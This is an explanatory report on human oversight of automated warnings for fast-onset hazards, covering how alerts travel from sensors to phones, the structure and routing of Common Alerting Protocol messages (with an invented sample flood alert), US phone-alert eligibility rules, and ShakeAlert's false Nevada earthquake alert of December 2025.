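# Human oversight of automated public warnings for fast-onset hazards, and the role of the Common Alerting Protocol

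## How a warning travels from sensor to phone, and where a person can intervene

A public warning system detects signs of danger and tells people in a particular area to protect themselves. Sensors pick up the event, a person or a program judges whether it is serious enough to warn people, and phones, broadcasters and sirens carry the warning. The hardest cases are fast-onset hazards, which reach people seconds to a few hours after anyone can first detect them: earthquakes, tsunamis that start close to shore, tornadoes, flash floods, wildfires and lahars (volcanic mudflows).

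Warnings for fast-onset hazards are routine. The US National Weather Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings and 5,230 flash flood warnings in 2025, according to a presentation by its director, Graham (2026). *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (Boone and Rodriguez, 2026) reports that phone alerts gave people seconds of notice of earthquakes in California, Venezuela and Japan in a single week of June 2026. Venezuela has no public earthquake warning system of its own, so people there relied on Google's alerts for Android phones.

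*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. In real-time oversight, a person stops or changes a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people study many outputs and then change the system to prevent future harm. The paper is about AI, but the distinction applies to any warning software. When a message has to arrive within seconds, systemic oversight may be the only kind possible.

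### The steps of the chain

Instruments and software do almost all of the detection, because data arrive continuously from hundreds of places. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system for the US West Coast. One of its algorithms, EPIC, compares the latest ground motion at each seismometer with the motion just before it and registers a trigger when the ratio between the two rises sharply. Four triggers that fit a single earthquake are enough for an alert if the data pass quality checks.

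Software then estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, and the first estimates are rough. In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) replayed recordings of the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Türkiye in February 2023 through EPIC. The first alert came 4.6 seconds after the earthquake began, with the location 14 km off and an estimated magnitude of 5.6. By seven seconds, the location error had shrunk to 1.5 km. The estimated magnitude never rose above 6.7, because EPIC uses at most four seconds of data from each station and the rupture kept growing for much longer. A seismologist looking at the same few seconds of data would not have estimated the magnitude much better.

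Tsunamis leave more time, and people help estimate the danger. Scientists on duty around the clock at two US warning centres use an earthquake's magnitude, location and depth to decide whether it could have caused a tsunami. They typically send a first message within five minutes, according to *Tsunami Warning Centers* by NOAA, the weather service's parent agency. Japan aims for three minutes. To do this, the Japan Meteorological Agency simulates tsunamis from many possible earthquakes in advance, according to its *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013). When a real earthquake strikes, a computer finds the closest match and retrieves its predicted wave heights for 66 stretches of coast.

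The next step is to decide whether to warn, by comparing the estimate with a threshold. ShakeAlert's software does this automatically. For a tornado, a forecaster decides after weighing the radar images and any reports from spotters. In both cases, messages are mostly built from templates. Software fills in the hazard, the area and the advice, and a forecaster may adjust them. The message is usually sent in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), an open format for warnings about any hazard over any channel.

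An alerting authority, a body with the legal power to issue public warnings for a given area and hazard, must also authorise the warning. An official can approve each message, or the authority can adopt a rule and so approve in advance every alert that satisfies it. Earthquake warnings depend on advance approval.

The message then reaches a gateway, a system that receives alerts from many authorities, checks them and passes them on to broadcast channels. The US federal gateway is the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS). Software does this work. It checks the sender and the format, but it cannot verify that the hazard is real.

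From here on, small choices people made earlier in the process can have large automatic effects. US tsunami alerts have several levels, and only the highest, "warning", sets off phone alerts, broadcast interruptions and sirens, because automated systems recognise its code. When the weather service decided to remove the lower "advisory" level, its state and territory partners raised concerns. The service then offered to either remove the level completely or replace it, most likely with a second type of warning. The partners initially voted for the second warning if a change had to be made. The Washington State Tsunami Program's *United States Tsunami Alerting Analysis* (2026) judges it likely that the automated systems could not tell the two warning codes apart. Sirens might then cause people to evacuate the coast for waves of one to three feet, which endanger swimmers and boats but do not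 flood the land.

Phones receive the message mainly by cell broadcast, which is also how Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA), the US service, sends short warnings to all compatible phones in an area. An ordinary text message has to be delivered to each number separately. With cell broadcast, the network selects the masts that cover the danger area, and each mast transmits the message on a channel that every compatible phone in range monitors. The network needs no phone numbers, and the number of recipients should make little difference to speed. *Latency and geofence testing of wireless emergency alerts* (McBride, Sumy and colleagues, 2023) supports this with two tests, one on a set of phones in Oakland and the other with members of the public across San Diego County. Median delivery took 6 to 12 seconds, with similar results in both tests despite the very different numbers of people, and cheap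 phones did as well as smartphones. By contrast, Marcou and colleagues found that MyShake, an app that relays ShakeAlert's warnings, tends to slow down as the number of recipients grows.

No one can recall a cell broadcast from phones that have already sounded, so the last step, update or cancellation, means sending another message, which may not get through. Tsunami centres do this routinely, using sea-level readings to confirm, change or cancel their first warning. Even so, an error in the first warning can have serious consequences, as Japan's experience in March 2011 shows. Three minutes after the magnitude 9.0 earthquake, the Japan Meteorological Agency forecast waves of six metres for Miyagi Prefecture. Its magnitude estimate was far too low, and 28 minutes after the earthquake it used data from an offshore buoy to raise the forecast to more than ten metres. The agency later acknowledged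 that the low forecast may have led some people to trust their seawalls and delay leaving. It now assumes the largest plausible earthquake whenever the early data are doubtful, partly because a power cut can prevent a second warning from arriving.

### Three arrangements of human control

With a human in the loop, no alert goes out until a person approves it, as with US tornado warnings. With a human on the loop, alerts go out automatically while a person watches and can cancel or correct them. For example, a river gauge might trigger sirens that a duty officer can silence before issuing an all-clear. Under fully automatic alerting, such as ShakeAlert's public warnings, people set the rules and review the results, but no one can stop or change an individual alert before people have acted on it.

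A single warning chain can combine human and automated decisions. A scientist is in the loop when a US tsunami centre issues a warning, but the sirens that respond to the warning's code may need no further human approval.

The people who set the rules for sending alerts have substantial control over who is warned. In the Türkiye simulation, Marcou and colleagues kept the earthquake and software the same and varied only the predicted shaking at which a phone would receive an alert, measured on the Modified Mercalli Intensity scale. With the threshold at 3 or 4, nearly everyone who experienced very strong shaking (7 or more) got an alert, but with the threshold at 5, 52 per cent of the people at intensity 7 got none.

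Any threshold produces two types of error. A false alert warns the public of an event that did not happen or was far below the level warned of. A missed or late alert means the hazard was real but the warning was not sent, or was sent too late to help. Lowering the threshold reduces missed alerts but adds false ones, and better sensors cannot eliminate either. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2017) reports that actual shaking typically differs from the prediction by a factor of two, even when the earthquake's size and position are known exactly.

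Human approval does not guarantee accuracy either. According to the National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget*, 74 to 77 per cent of US tornado warnings between fiscal years 2003 and 2005 were false alarms, and forecasters still failed to warn of roughly a quarter of tornadoes. Those forecasters were making difficult judgements from ambiguous evidence. A reviewer who only confirms what a machine proposes also faces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long spells of passive monitoring, and that workplaces can make this worse by rewarding quick acceptance. They worry most about overseers who are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

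### Why some hazards allow more time than others

Lead time is the time between a person receiving an alert and the hazard reaching them. Official statistics often start counting earlier. For tornadoes, NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes* counts from when a forecaster issues the warning, so its figure includes the time the message takes to reach people and overstates the lead time they get.

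Earthquakes leave the least time for a person to intervene, because the first detectable sign is the earthquake itself and its waves travel several kilometres per second. According to Caltech, California's alerts typically arrive five to eight seconds after an earthquake starts, and people within about ten miles of the epicentre will probably feel significant shaking before then. Farther away, the West Coast system could give up to tens of seconds of warning. Mexico City can get a minute or more because it is several hundred miles from the offshore faults that most threaten it, according to USGS.

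Seismic waves travel about 100 times faster than a tsunami, so warning centres detect the earthquake well before the water arrives. Local tsunamis still reach the nearest coasts in less than an hour and sometimes in minutes, according to NOAA. In 1992 a small tsunami took about 20 minutes to reach Eureka, California, and 50 to reach Crescent City, according to the City of Lincoln City's *Awareness Information*. On 20 April 2026 an earthquake struck off northern Japan at 4.53pm, according to the South China Morning Post, and the first wave reached the port of Miyako at 5.10pm, according to bne IntelliNews' *Tsunami of 80cm observed at Kuji, Iwate* (2026). A warning issued three minutes after such an earthquake would leave people about 14 minutes to get uphill.

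Forecasters look for signs of a tornado in a storm before one touches the ground. The average lead time for tornado warnings was 13 minutes in each fiscal year from 2003 to 2005. It is unlikely to have risen greatly since then, because the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the weather service has consistently missed its lead-time goals since fiscal year 2011. Newer forecasting tools may change this. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 In a Flash* reports that an experimental system gave up to two hours' notice in some cases.

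Flash flood warnings give people more time on average, because rain has to fall and run off before a river rises. The mean lead time was 41 to 54 minutes in the same three years, and the current goal is 65 minutes. Lead time can vary widely within a single flood. In the Texas floods of July 2025, Scripps News reported a lead time of 106 minutes around the town of Hunt and 26 minutes in Kerrville, less than ten miles downstream.

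Lahars follow river valleys down from a volcano, so a town's warning time depends mostly on how far down the valley it lies and how close the sensors are to the source. *A Review on the Development of Earthquake Warning System Using Low-Cost Sensors* groups volcano warnings with tsunami and flood warnings, which can give minutes or hours of notice.

### What ten seconds cost in an earthquake

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. P waves, which compress and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, are fast and usually weak. S waves, which shake the rock from side to side, arrive later and do more damage. Early warning relies on the time between their arrivals and on radio signals travelling faster than either wave. Treating the S wave's arrival as the deadline for a warning is a fair simplification. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues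 (2018) examined 48,841 recordings and found that strong motion most often arrives with the S wave.

Marcou and colleagues write the warning time as

warning time = S-wave arrival − time to issue the alert − time to deliver it

with both of the first two terms counted from the start of the earthquake. Take a town 60 km from the epicentre, with P waves travelling at 6 km per second and S waves at 3.5. The P wave arrives after 10 seconds and the S wave after 17.1. Allow five seconds to detect the earthquake and issue the alert, and five more for delivery. Phones then sound at 10 seconds, leaving 7.1 seconds of warning. USGS (2020) puts the average time people need to react at five seconds, so many could at least begin to take cover.

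Now let a duty officer spend ten seconds checking the alert. Phones sound at 20 seconds, 2.9 seconds after the S wave has hit. The same arithmetic for other distances gives:

| Distance from epicentre | S wave arrives | Warning without a check | Warning with a ten-second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 8.6 s | none (1.4 s late) | none (11.4 s late) |
| 60 km | 17.1 s | 7.1 s | none (2.9 s late) |
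| 100 km | 28.6 s | 18.6 s | 8.6 s |
| 150 km | 42.9 s | 32.9 s | 22.9 s |

Every epicentre has a blind zone around it where the alert comes too late. In this example, the check doubles the zone's radius from 35 to 70 km, which quadruples its area. Slow delivery has a similar effect. If delivery took 12 seconds, the slow end of the WEA test results, the town at 60 km would have a tenth of a second left even without the check.

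Waiting for certainty also uses up warning time, whether a person or an automated system makes the decision. An earthquake takes time to grow, and its final size can't be determined from its first moments. Minson and colleagues calculated that even a perfect system with no delays would need about 18 seconds to establish that someone 65 km away should expect shaking above a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, while the S wave would cover that distance in 18.6 seconds.

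Some people are far enough from the epicentre that there is time for a person to check the alert before strong shaking reaches them, and in a very large earthquake they may be in serious danger. At one station in Antakya, 133 km from the epicentre of the 2023 Türkiye earthquake, the simulated alert came 25 seconds before the S wave and 64 seconds before the worst shaking. Ten seconds of review would have left 15 seconds before the S wave. In Gaziantep, a city of two million much closer to the epicentre, the total warning time was about five seconds.

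## What a Common Alerting Protocol message contains and how software acts on it

The Common Alerting Protocol gives sirens, broadcasters and phone networks a single warning format that they can all read and act on automatically, so an authority does not need separate software for each channel. The idea came from a November 2000 report by the US National Science and Technology Council, which called for a standard method to "collect and relay instantaneously and automatically all types of hazard ...". A working group of more than 130 emergency managers and technical specialists took up the recommendation in 2001, and trials in Virginia and California followed, according to ITU's *Common alerting protocol (CAP 1.2)* (2014).

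Botterell writes in *The Common Alerting Protocol* (2006) that some members of the group that developed the protocol were current or former officials frustrated with official channels. They worked as volunteers, as in an open-source software project. OASIS, a non-profit standards body, adopted the first version in 2004 and version 1.2, which current guidance still uses, in July 2010. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published a technically equivalent text in 2014.

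CAP is now in use on every inhabited continent. At a workshop in Rome in October 2025, the developers of one open-source alert server said they collect messages from more than 200 CAP feeds, which publish about 300,000 updates a day. Another group described an archive of over 8 million alerts. Christian's *Report of the 2025 CAP Implementation Workshop and Training* gives these figures and describes 25 tsunami sirens on Italy's Aeolian Islands that CAP messages set off. Adoption has gaps, even in rich countries. *FireOPS* (Wallner, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) describes an alerting platform for volunteer firefighters that 132 Austrian brigades had installed by May 2026. The platform uses proprietary interfaces, and CAP support is planned.

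### The blocks of a message

A CAP message is usually a text file in XML, a format that places each piece of information between named tags. This invented example warns of a flash flood in a fictional county:

```xml
<alert xmlns="urn:oasis:names:tc:emergency:cap:1.2">
  <identifier>ALDER-2026-0417</identifier>
  <sender>alder-county-em</sender>
  <sent>2026-05-09T02:14:00-05:00</sent>
  <status>Actual</status>
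  <msgType>Alert</msgType>
  <source>Mill Creek gauge 12</source>
  <scope>Public</scope>
  <info>
    <category>Met</category>
    <event>Flash flood</event>
    <responseType>Evacuate</responseType>
    <urgency>Immediate</urgency>
    <severity>Severe</severity>
    <certainty>Observed</certainty>
    <audience>Everyone in the valley</audience>
    <eventCode>
      <valueName>SAME</valueName>
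      <value>FFW</value>
    </eventCode>
    <expires>2026-05-09T05:15:00-05:00</expires>
    <senderName>Alder County Emergency Management</senderName>
    <headline>Flash flood on Mill Creek: go to high ground now</headline>
    <instruction>Leave the valley floor on foot. Do not drive through water.</instruction>
    <area>
      <areaDesc>Mill Creek valley, Alder Dam to Route 9</areaDesc>
      <polygon>41.32,-96.81 41.32,-96.70 41.21,-96.66 41.19,-96.77 41.32,-96.81</polygon>
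      <geocode>
        <valueName>SAME</valueName>
        <value>099001</value>
      </geocode>
    </area>
  </info>
</alert>
```

The outer **alert** block identifies the message and controls how software handles it. CAP requires six fields in this block. Three of them, `identifier`, `sender` and `sent`, together distinguish the message from all others. `status` separates a real warning ("Actual") from an exercise, a test, a draft or an internal system message. `msgType` marks the message as a new alert, an update, a cancellation, an acknowledgement or an error notice. `scope` is "Public" for general release, "Restricted" for users with an operational need, or "Private" for named addresses. The optional `source` field names the alert's specific origin, in this case a river gauge.

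The **info** block describes the hazard. Its compulsory fields are a broad category ("Met" covers weather and floods), the type of event in free text, and three codes that grade the danger:

| Field | Permitted values and their meaning |
|---|---|
| `urgency` | Immediate (act now); Expected (act within the next hour); Future (act in the near future); Past (no action needed any more); Unknown |
| `severity` | Extreme (extraordinary threat to life or property); Severe (significant threat); Moderate (possible threat); Minor (little or no known threat); Unknown |
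| `certainty` | Observed (has happened or is happening); Likely (probability above about 50 per cent); Possible (about 50 per cent or below); Unlikely (close to zero); Unknown |

Most of the information the public would want is optional. `responseType` gives the advice as a code, such as "Shelter", "Evacuate" or "AllClear", and `instruction` gives it in full. `expires` gives the time when the information lapses. If the sender leaves it out, each recipient can decide when the warning ends. One message can hold several info blocks, for example to give the same warning in two languages.

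The **area** block must include a description in words. For software, the sender can add a `polygon` (a list of map coordinates that ends where it began), a `circle`, or a `geocode` (a predefined code for a place such as a county). The sender can also set a range of altitudes, for example to warn aircraft away from a fire. CAP does not require the block itself, so a message with no location can be valid.

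A **resource** block, absent from the example, attaches or links to a file such as a map or a recording.

### From the gateway to the phone

When the county submits the message, the gateway confirms who sent it and compares the file with the CAP schema, a machine-readable list of permitted fields and values. A severity of "Severe" passes this check and "Very bad" fails it. The coded fields then settle a series of questions that an operator would otherwise have to answer:

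| Field in the example | Automatic result | Result with another value |
|---|---|---|
| `status`: Actual | Treat as a live warning | "Test": recipients disregard it |
| `msgType`: Alert | Start a new warning | "Cancel": end an earlier one |
| `scope`: Public | Release to everyone | "Restricted": release to known users only |
| `urgency`, `severity`, `certainty`: Immediate, Severe, Observed | Eligible for phone alerts | "Future", "Moderate" or "Possible": not eligible |
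| `polygon` | Select masts that cover the valley | A larger shape: more phones sound |
| `expires`: 05:15 | Treat as lapsed from 05:15 | A later time: the warning stays active longer |

IPAWS passes eligible messages to participating phone companies, each of which runs its own gateway. *Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2023), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each gateway to authenticate the connection, check the message again and return an error immediately if the check fails. The gateway must then convert the polygon into a set of transmitters. The alert must reach the whole target area and extend no more than a tenth of a mile beyond it, except where older phones or networks cannot do this. The text can be up to 360 characters long, or 90 on older parts of a network.

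Once the county submits the message, software can deliver it to phones without anyone else reading it. A mistake in the target area can therefore send an alert to far too many people, as in January 2025, when an evacuation alert meant for one part of Los Angeles County went to about ten million people.

The same regulations require each company to log when an alert arrived and when it went out, or the error code if the gateway rejected it, and to keep the log for at least 12 months. Federal officials can request these logs, and emergency agencies can request the entries on their own alerts. Investigators can use the logs to trace a delay or a lost message, but not to determine whether the warning was justified.

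### The rule that decides which warnings reach US phones

US regulations recognise a small number of alert classes for WEA. Warnings of natural hazards normally qualify as "imminent threat" alerts, and for these section 10.400 of the telecommunications code sets a minimum on each of the three grading codes:

- `urgency` must be Immediate or Expected
- `severity` must be Extreme or Severe
- `certainty` must be Observed or Likely

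The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification* still had this wording in February 2026. Each of the three codes has five possible values, and the rule accepts eight of the 125 combinations.

The Mill Creek message is Immediate, Severe and Observed, so it passes. Suppose a forecaster had looked at the same valley two hours earlier and estimated a 40 per cent chance that thunderstorms would stall over the hills. If they did, a flash flood would hit a crowded campsite within the hour. The accurate codes would be Expected, Extreme and Possible, and the message would fail only because of its certainty code. The regulations also allow a "public safety message", but only in connection with an alert that has already qualified, so the forecaster could not use that class instead.

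The three minimums apply separately, so very high severity cannot make up for lower certainty. For example, a 40 per cent chance of a flood that would kill 50 people means 20 expected deaths, while a 60 per cent chance of a flood that would kill two means 1.2. If senders code both accurately, only the warning for the less deadly flood reaches phones.

Even so, there is a reasonable case for the rule. A phone alert interrupts everyone in the area, and phone companies may let customers switch off imminent-threat alerts. Someone who does this after several false alerts will also miss the next real one. A warning that fails the test can still go out through other channels, such as apps and radio.

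A larger problem is that software applies the rule to codes whose accuracy it cannot check. If the forecaster changes "Possible" to "Likely", the message passes. Botterell noticed in 2006 that people in authority are tempted to claim more certainty than they have, because admitting doubt may look like poor work or weaken the warning. The WEA rule gives them another reason to overstate their certainty.

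Tornado warnings show how loosely the certainty code can relate to probability. At the false-alarm rates of 2003 to 2005, a warning had roughly a one-in-four chance of being right, which corresponds to "Possible", yet tornado warnings routinely reach phones. One defence is that the code can describe the storm on the radar instead of the tornado it may produce. Similarly, a sample message in the ITU text codes a severe thunderstorm as "Observed" because radar has detected the storm, while the description gives damaging winds only as likely. Both readings are defensible, but they allow the same code to stand for very different probabilities.

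For many alerts, people make part of the decision well before any emergency. According to training material from FEMA, the federal agency that runs IPAWS, alerting administrators determine which types of event fit the imminent-threat class. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which wrote the WEA rules, is reconsidering the wider system. McLane (2026), in *From the Commission, WEA Questions and Other Matters*, summarises the FCC's questions about how to make phone and broadcast alerts more effective.

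### Drafts, tests and corrections

CAP has several features that let people check a warning before release or correct it afterwards. One is the "Draft" status, which lets a program write the complete message, including its polygon and instructions, before a person changes the status to "Actual". Demand for this kind of human review is likely to grow. Ahmed Lyahou of the software company Intersec told the Rome workshop that AI could generate alert messages, choose channels and zones, and keep CAP alerts up to date, but he stressed that people must still validate the results. The format cannot enforce this validation, because a program can also change "Draft" to "Actual".

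The "Test" and "Exercise" statuses let staff practise with complete messages. Avoiding a false public warning then depends on this single field being set correctly and on every receiving system processing it correctly. The US rules add a second safeguard for the monthly WEA test, which must use a defined test message and may not use real event codes.

Once a warning is out, a human on the loop can send an update or a cancellation. Either one names the original in its `references` field by repeating the sender, identifier and time. To withdraw the Mill Creek alert, the county would send a message of type "Cancel" with this line:

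```xml
<references>alder-county-em,ALDER-2026-0417,2026-05-09T02:14:00-05:00</references>
```

Software can then find the right warning without interpreting any text. The ITU document describes how this should work after a false alert. Officials notice the mistake on their monitoring screens and send a cancellation. Telephone diallers still working through their lists stop calling, broadcasters transmit a correction, and road signs return to normal. The scenario assumes someone is watching and ready to act, which may be optimistic. Hawaii took 38 minutes to send phones a correction after its false missile alert of January 2018.

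In the ITU scenario, the "Cancel" code withdraws a warning that should never have gone out. OASIS's *Event Terms List* (2025), a draft guide for people who build alerting systems, also uses it to end a warning once the danger has passed. Anyone studying errors therefore cannot tell from the message type alone whether a cancelled warning was a mistake. The sender can give the reason in text, but a cancellation is valid without an explanation.

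CAP also supports optional digital signatures. The sender's software uses a private key to compute a code from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A receiver that cannot verify a signature must not reject the message for that reason, but should tell the user that the signature was not verified. A missing software component should not block a tornado warning, but this rule means that some systems will act on messages whose signatures they have not checked.

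In 2006, Botterell found that most CAP systems relied on a trusted server instead. The sender logged in to the server, and everyone downstream assumed it had checked the sender's identity. Signatures would protect a message along its whole route, but someone has to track which keys belong to which officials and revoke them when officials leave. SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026) describes a planned US system of authentication IDs that will verify alerts and stop unauthorised or duplicate ones. These measures protect against impostors, but a genuine authority or its software can still sign a false alert.

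### Human review and the chance of error

No required field in CAP records whether a person reviewed the message. The six required fields in the alert block and the five in the info block identify the message, specify how to handle it and describe the hazard. A program could fill in all of them the same way a person would.

The optional `source` field comes closest to showing whether a person or a device originated an alert. The ITU definition gives "an operator or a specific device" as examples, but the field is free text, with no code to distinguish the two. The sample child-abduction alert in the ITU document gives the source as "SW", without explanation. Even a clear entry such as "Mill Creek gauge 12" identifies only where the evidence came from, not whether an official looked at the reading before the alert went out.

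Another sample, an earthquake report, does mention human review. Its description ends with the sentence "This event has now been reviewed by a seismologist". A human reader would find this useful, but software would have to interpret English prose to use it.

CAP's designers expected automatic alerts from the beginning, which helps explain these gaps. The ITU document includes a scenario in which a network of sensors on a beach detects a tsunami and activates sirens without human involvement, then sends a summary to regional and national networks. The designers gave automatic alerts the same format as other alerts, so a siren can respond to an official and to a sensor in the same way. This shared format helped different systems work together, and it also left each country to decide who must approve which alerts. India, which requires officials to approve alerts, and Canada, which sends earthquake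 alerts automatically, both use CAP.

CAP does not record the probability of error very well either. "Likely" covers any probability from just over 50 per cent to near certainty. "Observed" has no number attached, and an automatic detector that misreads its data would probably use it, because the event would appear to be happening. No standard field records the detector's past rate of false alerts.

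An authority could fill these gaps without a new version of the standard. CAP allows any number of `parameter` fields, each with a name and a value that the system's owners choose. A country could, for example, require a "HUMAN-REVIEW" field with the value "before release", "after release" or "none", and another field for the detector's false-alert rate over the past year. The messages would remain valid, and systems elsewhere could ignore the extra fields.

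This would help with oversight of the warning system as a whole, though it would do little for a person with ten seconds to take cover. With a reliable record of review, researchers could use the archive of 8 million alerts to compare how often reviewed and unreviewed warnings were cancelled, and to measure how many minutes the review took. At present they would have to ask each authority about its procedures.

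### Inconsistent codes, profiles and the event terms list

Automatic decisions are only as consistent as the codes that people and programs choose. One weather service may grade a river flood as "Severe" where a neighbouring service would choose "Moderate", and under a rule like the American one, only the first warning would reach phones. The `event` field accepts any text, so a simple program treats "flood", "floods" and "flooding" as three different values. The schema also accepts an empty `event` field. If the sender omits the language, software must assume US English, even if the text is in another language.

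Place codes have a similar weakness because they work only if the receiver knows the coding system. Botterell also points out that hazards rarely follow administrative boundaries. The ITU text advises senders to include a polygon or circle as well whenever possible.

Companies that redistribute warnings run into these problems every day. At the Rome workshop, Karl Gutbrod of the private weather service meteoblue said that CAP's documentation is solid but the standard allows too many different implementations. Other speakers reported that national systems convert CAP messages into cell broadcasts in different ways, and that software that collects alerts from many countries cannot easily sort them by event type.

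A CAP profile can deal with part of this by making an optional field compulsory or limiting a free-text field to a fixed list. MeteoAlarm combines warnings from 41 European weather services, and Christian describes its profile as standardising the most important values while leaving room for national details. In the United States, the WEA rules similarly require the event type, affected area, recommended action, expiry time and sending agency, several of which CAP leaves optional.

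Profiles make messages consistent within one system, but systems with different profiles can still use different terms for the same event. The OASIS event terms list is meant to give them a shared vocabulary. It assigns each type of event a standard term and a code, and the sender puts the code in the `eventCode` field. OASIS now strongly advises senders to include at least one code from the list in every message. They can also include their own national codes, because a message can have more than one `eventCode` field. A sender who finds no suitable term uses "other", so the receiver knows that the sender checked the list.

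Under the guide, senders and receivers should also use the two event fields for different purposes. The free-text `event` field is for the public and should use familiar local words, which an authority may change without notice. Software should rely on `eventCode` instead. The code in the Mill Creek message, "FFW", comes from SAME, an older US coding system for weather radio and broadcast alerts. A receiver in another country might not recognise it, and a code from the OASIS list would solve that.

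The list is voluntary and covers only the type of event. Two authorities that both use the code for a flash flood can still disagree about whether it is "Severe" or "Likely", and those judgements determine whether phones sound. To make these judgements consistent, authorities would need to share thresholds, such as a water depth or a calculated probability, and regularly compare the codes they chose with what then happened.

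### Message size, delay and satellites

The Mill Creek message is about 1,200 characters, or roughly 9,600 bits. A one-megabit-per-second connection carries that in a hundredth of a second, so the text adds little delay on an ordinary network, but attachments can add more. On one-way links, where receivers cannot download a file separately, CAP allows the sender to embed it in the message as text, which makes the file about a third larger.

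Most of the avoidable delay comes from how systems pass messages on, which CAP does not specify. Many authorities publish alerts as a web feed that other systems check at intervals. If a system checks every 60 seconds, a new alert waits 30 seconds on average and sometimes a full minute. This is tolerable for a flood an hour away, but even a short interval can be too long for an earthquake. The Austrian platform that Wallner and colleagues describe checks one of its sources every ten seconds, so an alert waits five seconds on average. That wait would use up most of the 7.1 seconds of warning in the earlier example of a town 60 km from an epicentre. Earthquake systems therefore need connections that deliver each message as soon as it is issued.

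Queues can add a little more delay. US phone companies' gateways must process alerts in the order they arrive, except for national alerts, which come from the president or the head of FEMA and go first. An "Immediate" urgency code helps a warning qualify for WEA but does not move it ahead of a missing-child alert that arrived first.

Satellites can reach people where there are no phone masts or where a disaster has destroyed them. US interest in satellite alerts has grown since the 2025 Texas floods, and D'Attaray (2026), in *Trump Signs Mystic Alerts Act Into Law After Deadly 2025 Texas Flood*, reports on a new law that aims to use satellites for emergency alerts in rural areas. However, some satellite links have so little capacity that message size becomes the main constraint.

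The ITU text includes a compact binary version of CAP, which replaces the tags and code words with short sequences of bits. It preserves all the information, so headlines and instructions still take up space and limit how much a message can shrink.

Warnings sent by navigation satellites, such as Europe's Galileo and Japan's QZSS, need to be much smaller. The Common Alert Message Format, designed for these satellites, fits the entire warning into 122 bits, about an eightieth of the Mill Creek message. That would hold only 17 characters of ordinary text, so the format has no free text. It uses numbers for the country, the type of hazard, its severity and timing, and an ellipse for the affected area. Ten bits select the advice from a library of predefined instructions stored in the receiver.

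A message this short has no room for CAP's `certainty` or `source` fields, or for local details that might save someone's life, such as which bridge is still open. An official can still decide whether to send the warning and which prewritten instructions to select, but cannot change their wording. Whoever writes the library has to choose phrases that will be safe in every flood or earthquake where an authority might use them.

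## ShakeAlert: the false Nevada earthquake of December 2025

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert sent people in western Nevada and northern California an alert to take cover from a magnitude 5.9 earthquake that had not happened. Robert de Groot, who leads the system's operations team, told KQED that it was the first "through and through" false alert. In earlier errors, the system had warned too many people about real earthquakes. ShakeAlert had been sending public alerts since 2019 in California and since 2021 in Oregon and Washington. It sends all its alerts, including the December one, without approval from anyone at USGS.

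### From ground motion to a message

ShakeAlert has nearly 1,700 seismic stations in the three states, according to *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025). It also takes data from neighbouring states such as Nevada, because earthquakes there can shake California. About 950 satellite-positioning stations track how far the ground moves. The seismic data go to four processing centres, at Caltech, Berkeley, the University of Washington and a USGS office at Moffett Field in California.

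*ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of the software that went live in March 2024. EPIC almost always makes the first detection. Where stations are dense, the first alert goes out about four to six seconds after an earthquake begins. EPIC cannot follow a large rupture as it grows, so its designers cap its magnitude estimates below 7.5.

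A second algorithm, FinDer, uses the strongest acceleration recorded so far at each station to fit a line along the part of the fault that has broken. A third, GFAST-PGD, estimates magnitude from the satellite-positioning data. ShakeAlert uses this estimate only if it is at least 7 and the other algorithms have already estimated at least 6.

A program called the Solution Aggregator combines these estimates. It first checks whether EPIC and FinDer have found the same earthquake by comparing the stations they used and when shaking peaked. Another program predicts the shaking and draws an eight-sided outline around the area that should experience each level of intensity. A final program, the Decision Module, publishes a message if the magnitude and the predicted shaking are high enough. The epicentre can lie outside the three states as long as the predicted shaking reaches them.

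### Thresholds and delivery

USGS does not alert phones directly. It publishes the message, and licensed operators deliver it under minimum thresholds that USGS set with the states' emergency agencies. McGuire and colleagues give these thresholds for the main public channels:

| Channel | Minimum magnitude | Minimum predicted intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alerts | 5.0 | 4 (light) |
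| MyShake app | 4.5 | 3 (weak) |
| Android phones, silent notice | 4.5 | 3 (weak) |
| Android phones, loud alert | 4.5 | 5 (moderate) |

Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, explain that USGS deliberately set the magnitude threshold below the level at which damage is likely, to allow for earthquakes whose magnitude the system underestimates. As a result, many people get alerts for shaking they barely notice. In June 2026 a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County set off alerts for more than a million people, some as far south as Modesto, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) attributes the alerts in Oakland, Berkeley and Concord, where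 people felt minimal shaking, to the "weak" intensity threshold.

Delivery is fastest over the internet, where large numbers of users can receive a message less than a second after USGS publishes it. MyShake takes two to five seconds. In the 2019 tests, WEA took between four seconds and tens of seconds, with a median of 6 to 12 seconds. McGuire and colleagues knew of no test since later upgrades. *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that in real earthquakes WEA messages often arrived after shaking had started, while app alerts generally took less than five seconds.

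To use WEA, USGS must send its warning through IPAWS, the gateway for CAP messages, and satisfy the federal "imminent threat" rule. That is why the WEA thresholds are higher than MyShake's. The route is also slower. Comparing the WEA median with MyShake's range suggests a delay of four to seven seconds, although the tests were not designed for this comparison. With S waves travelling at 3.5 km per second, that delay would widen the blind zone around the epicentre by 14 to 25 km.

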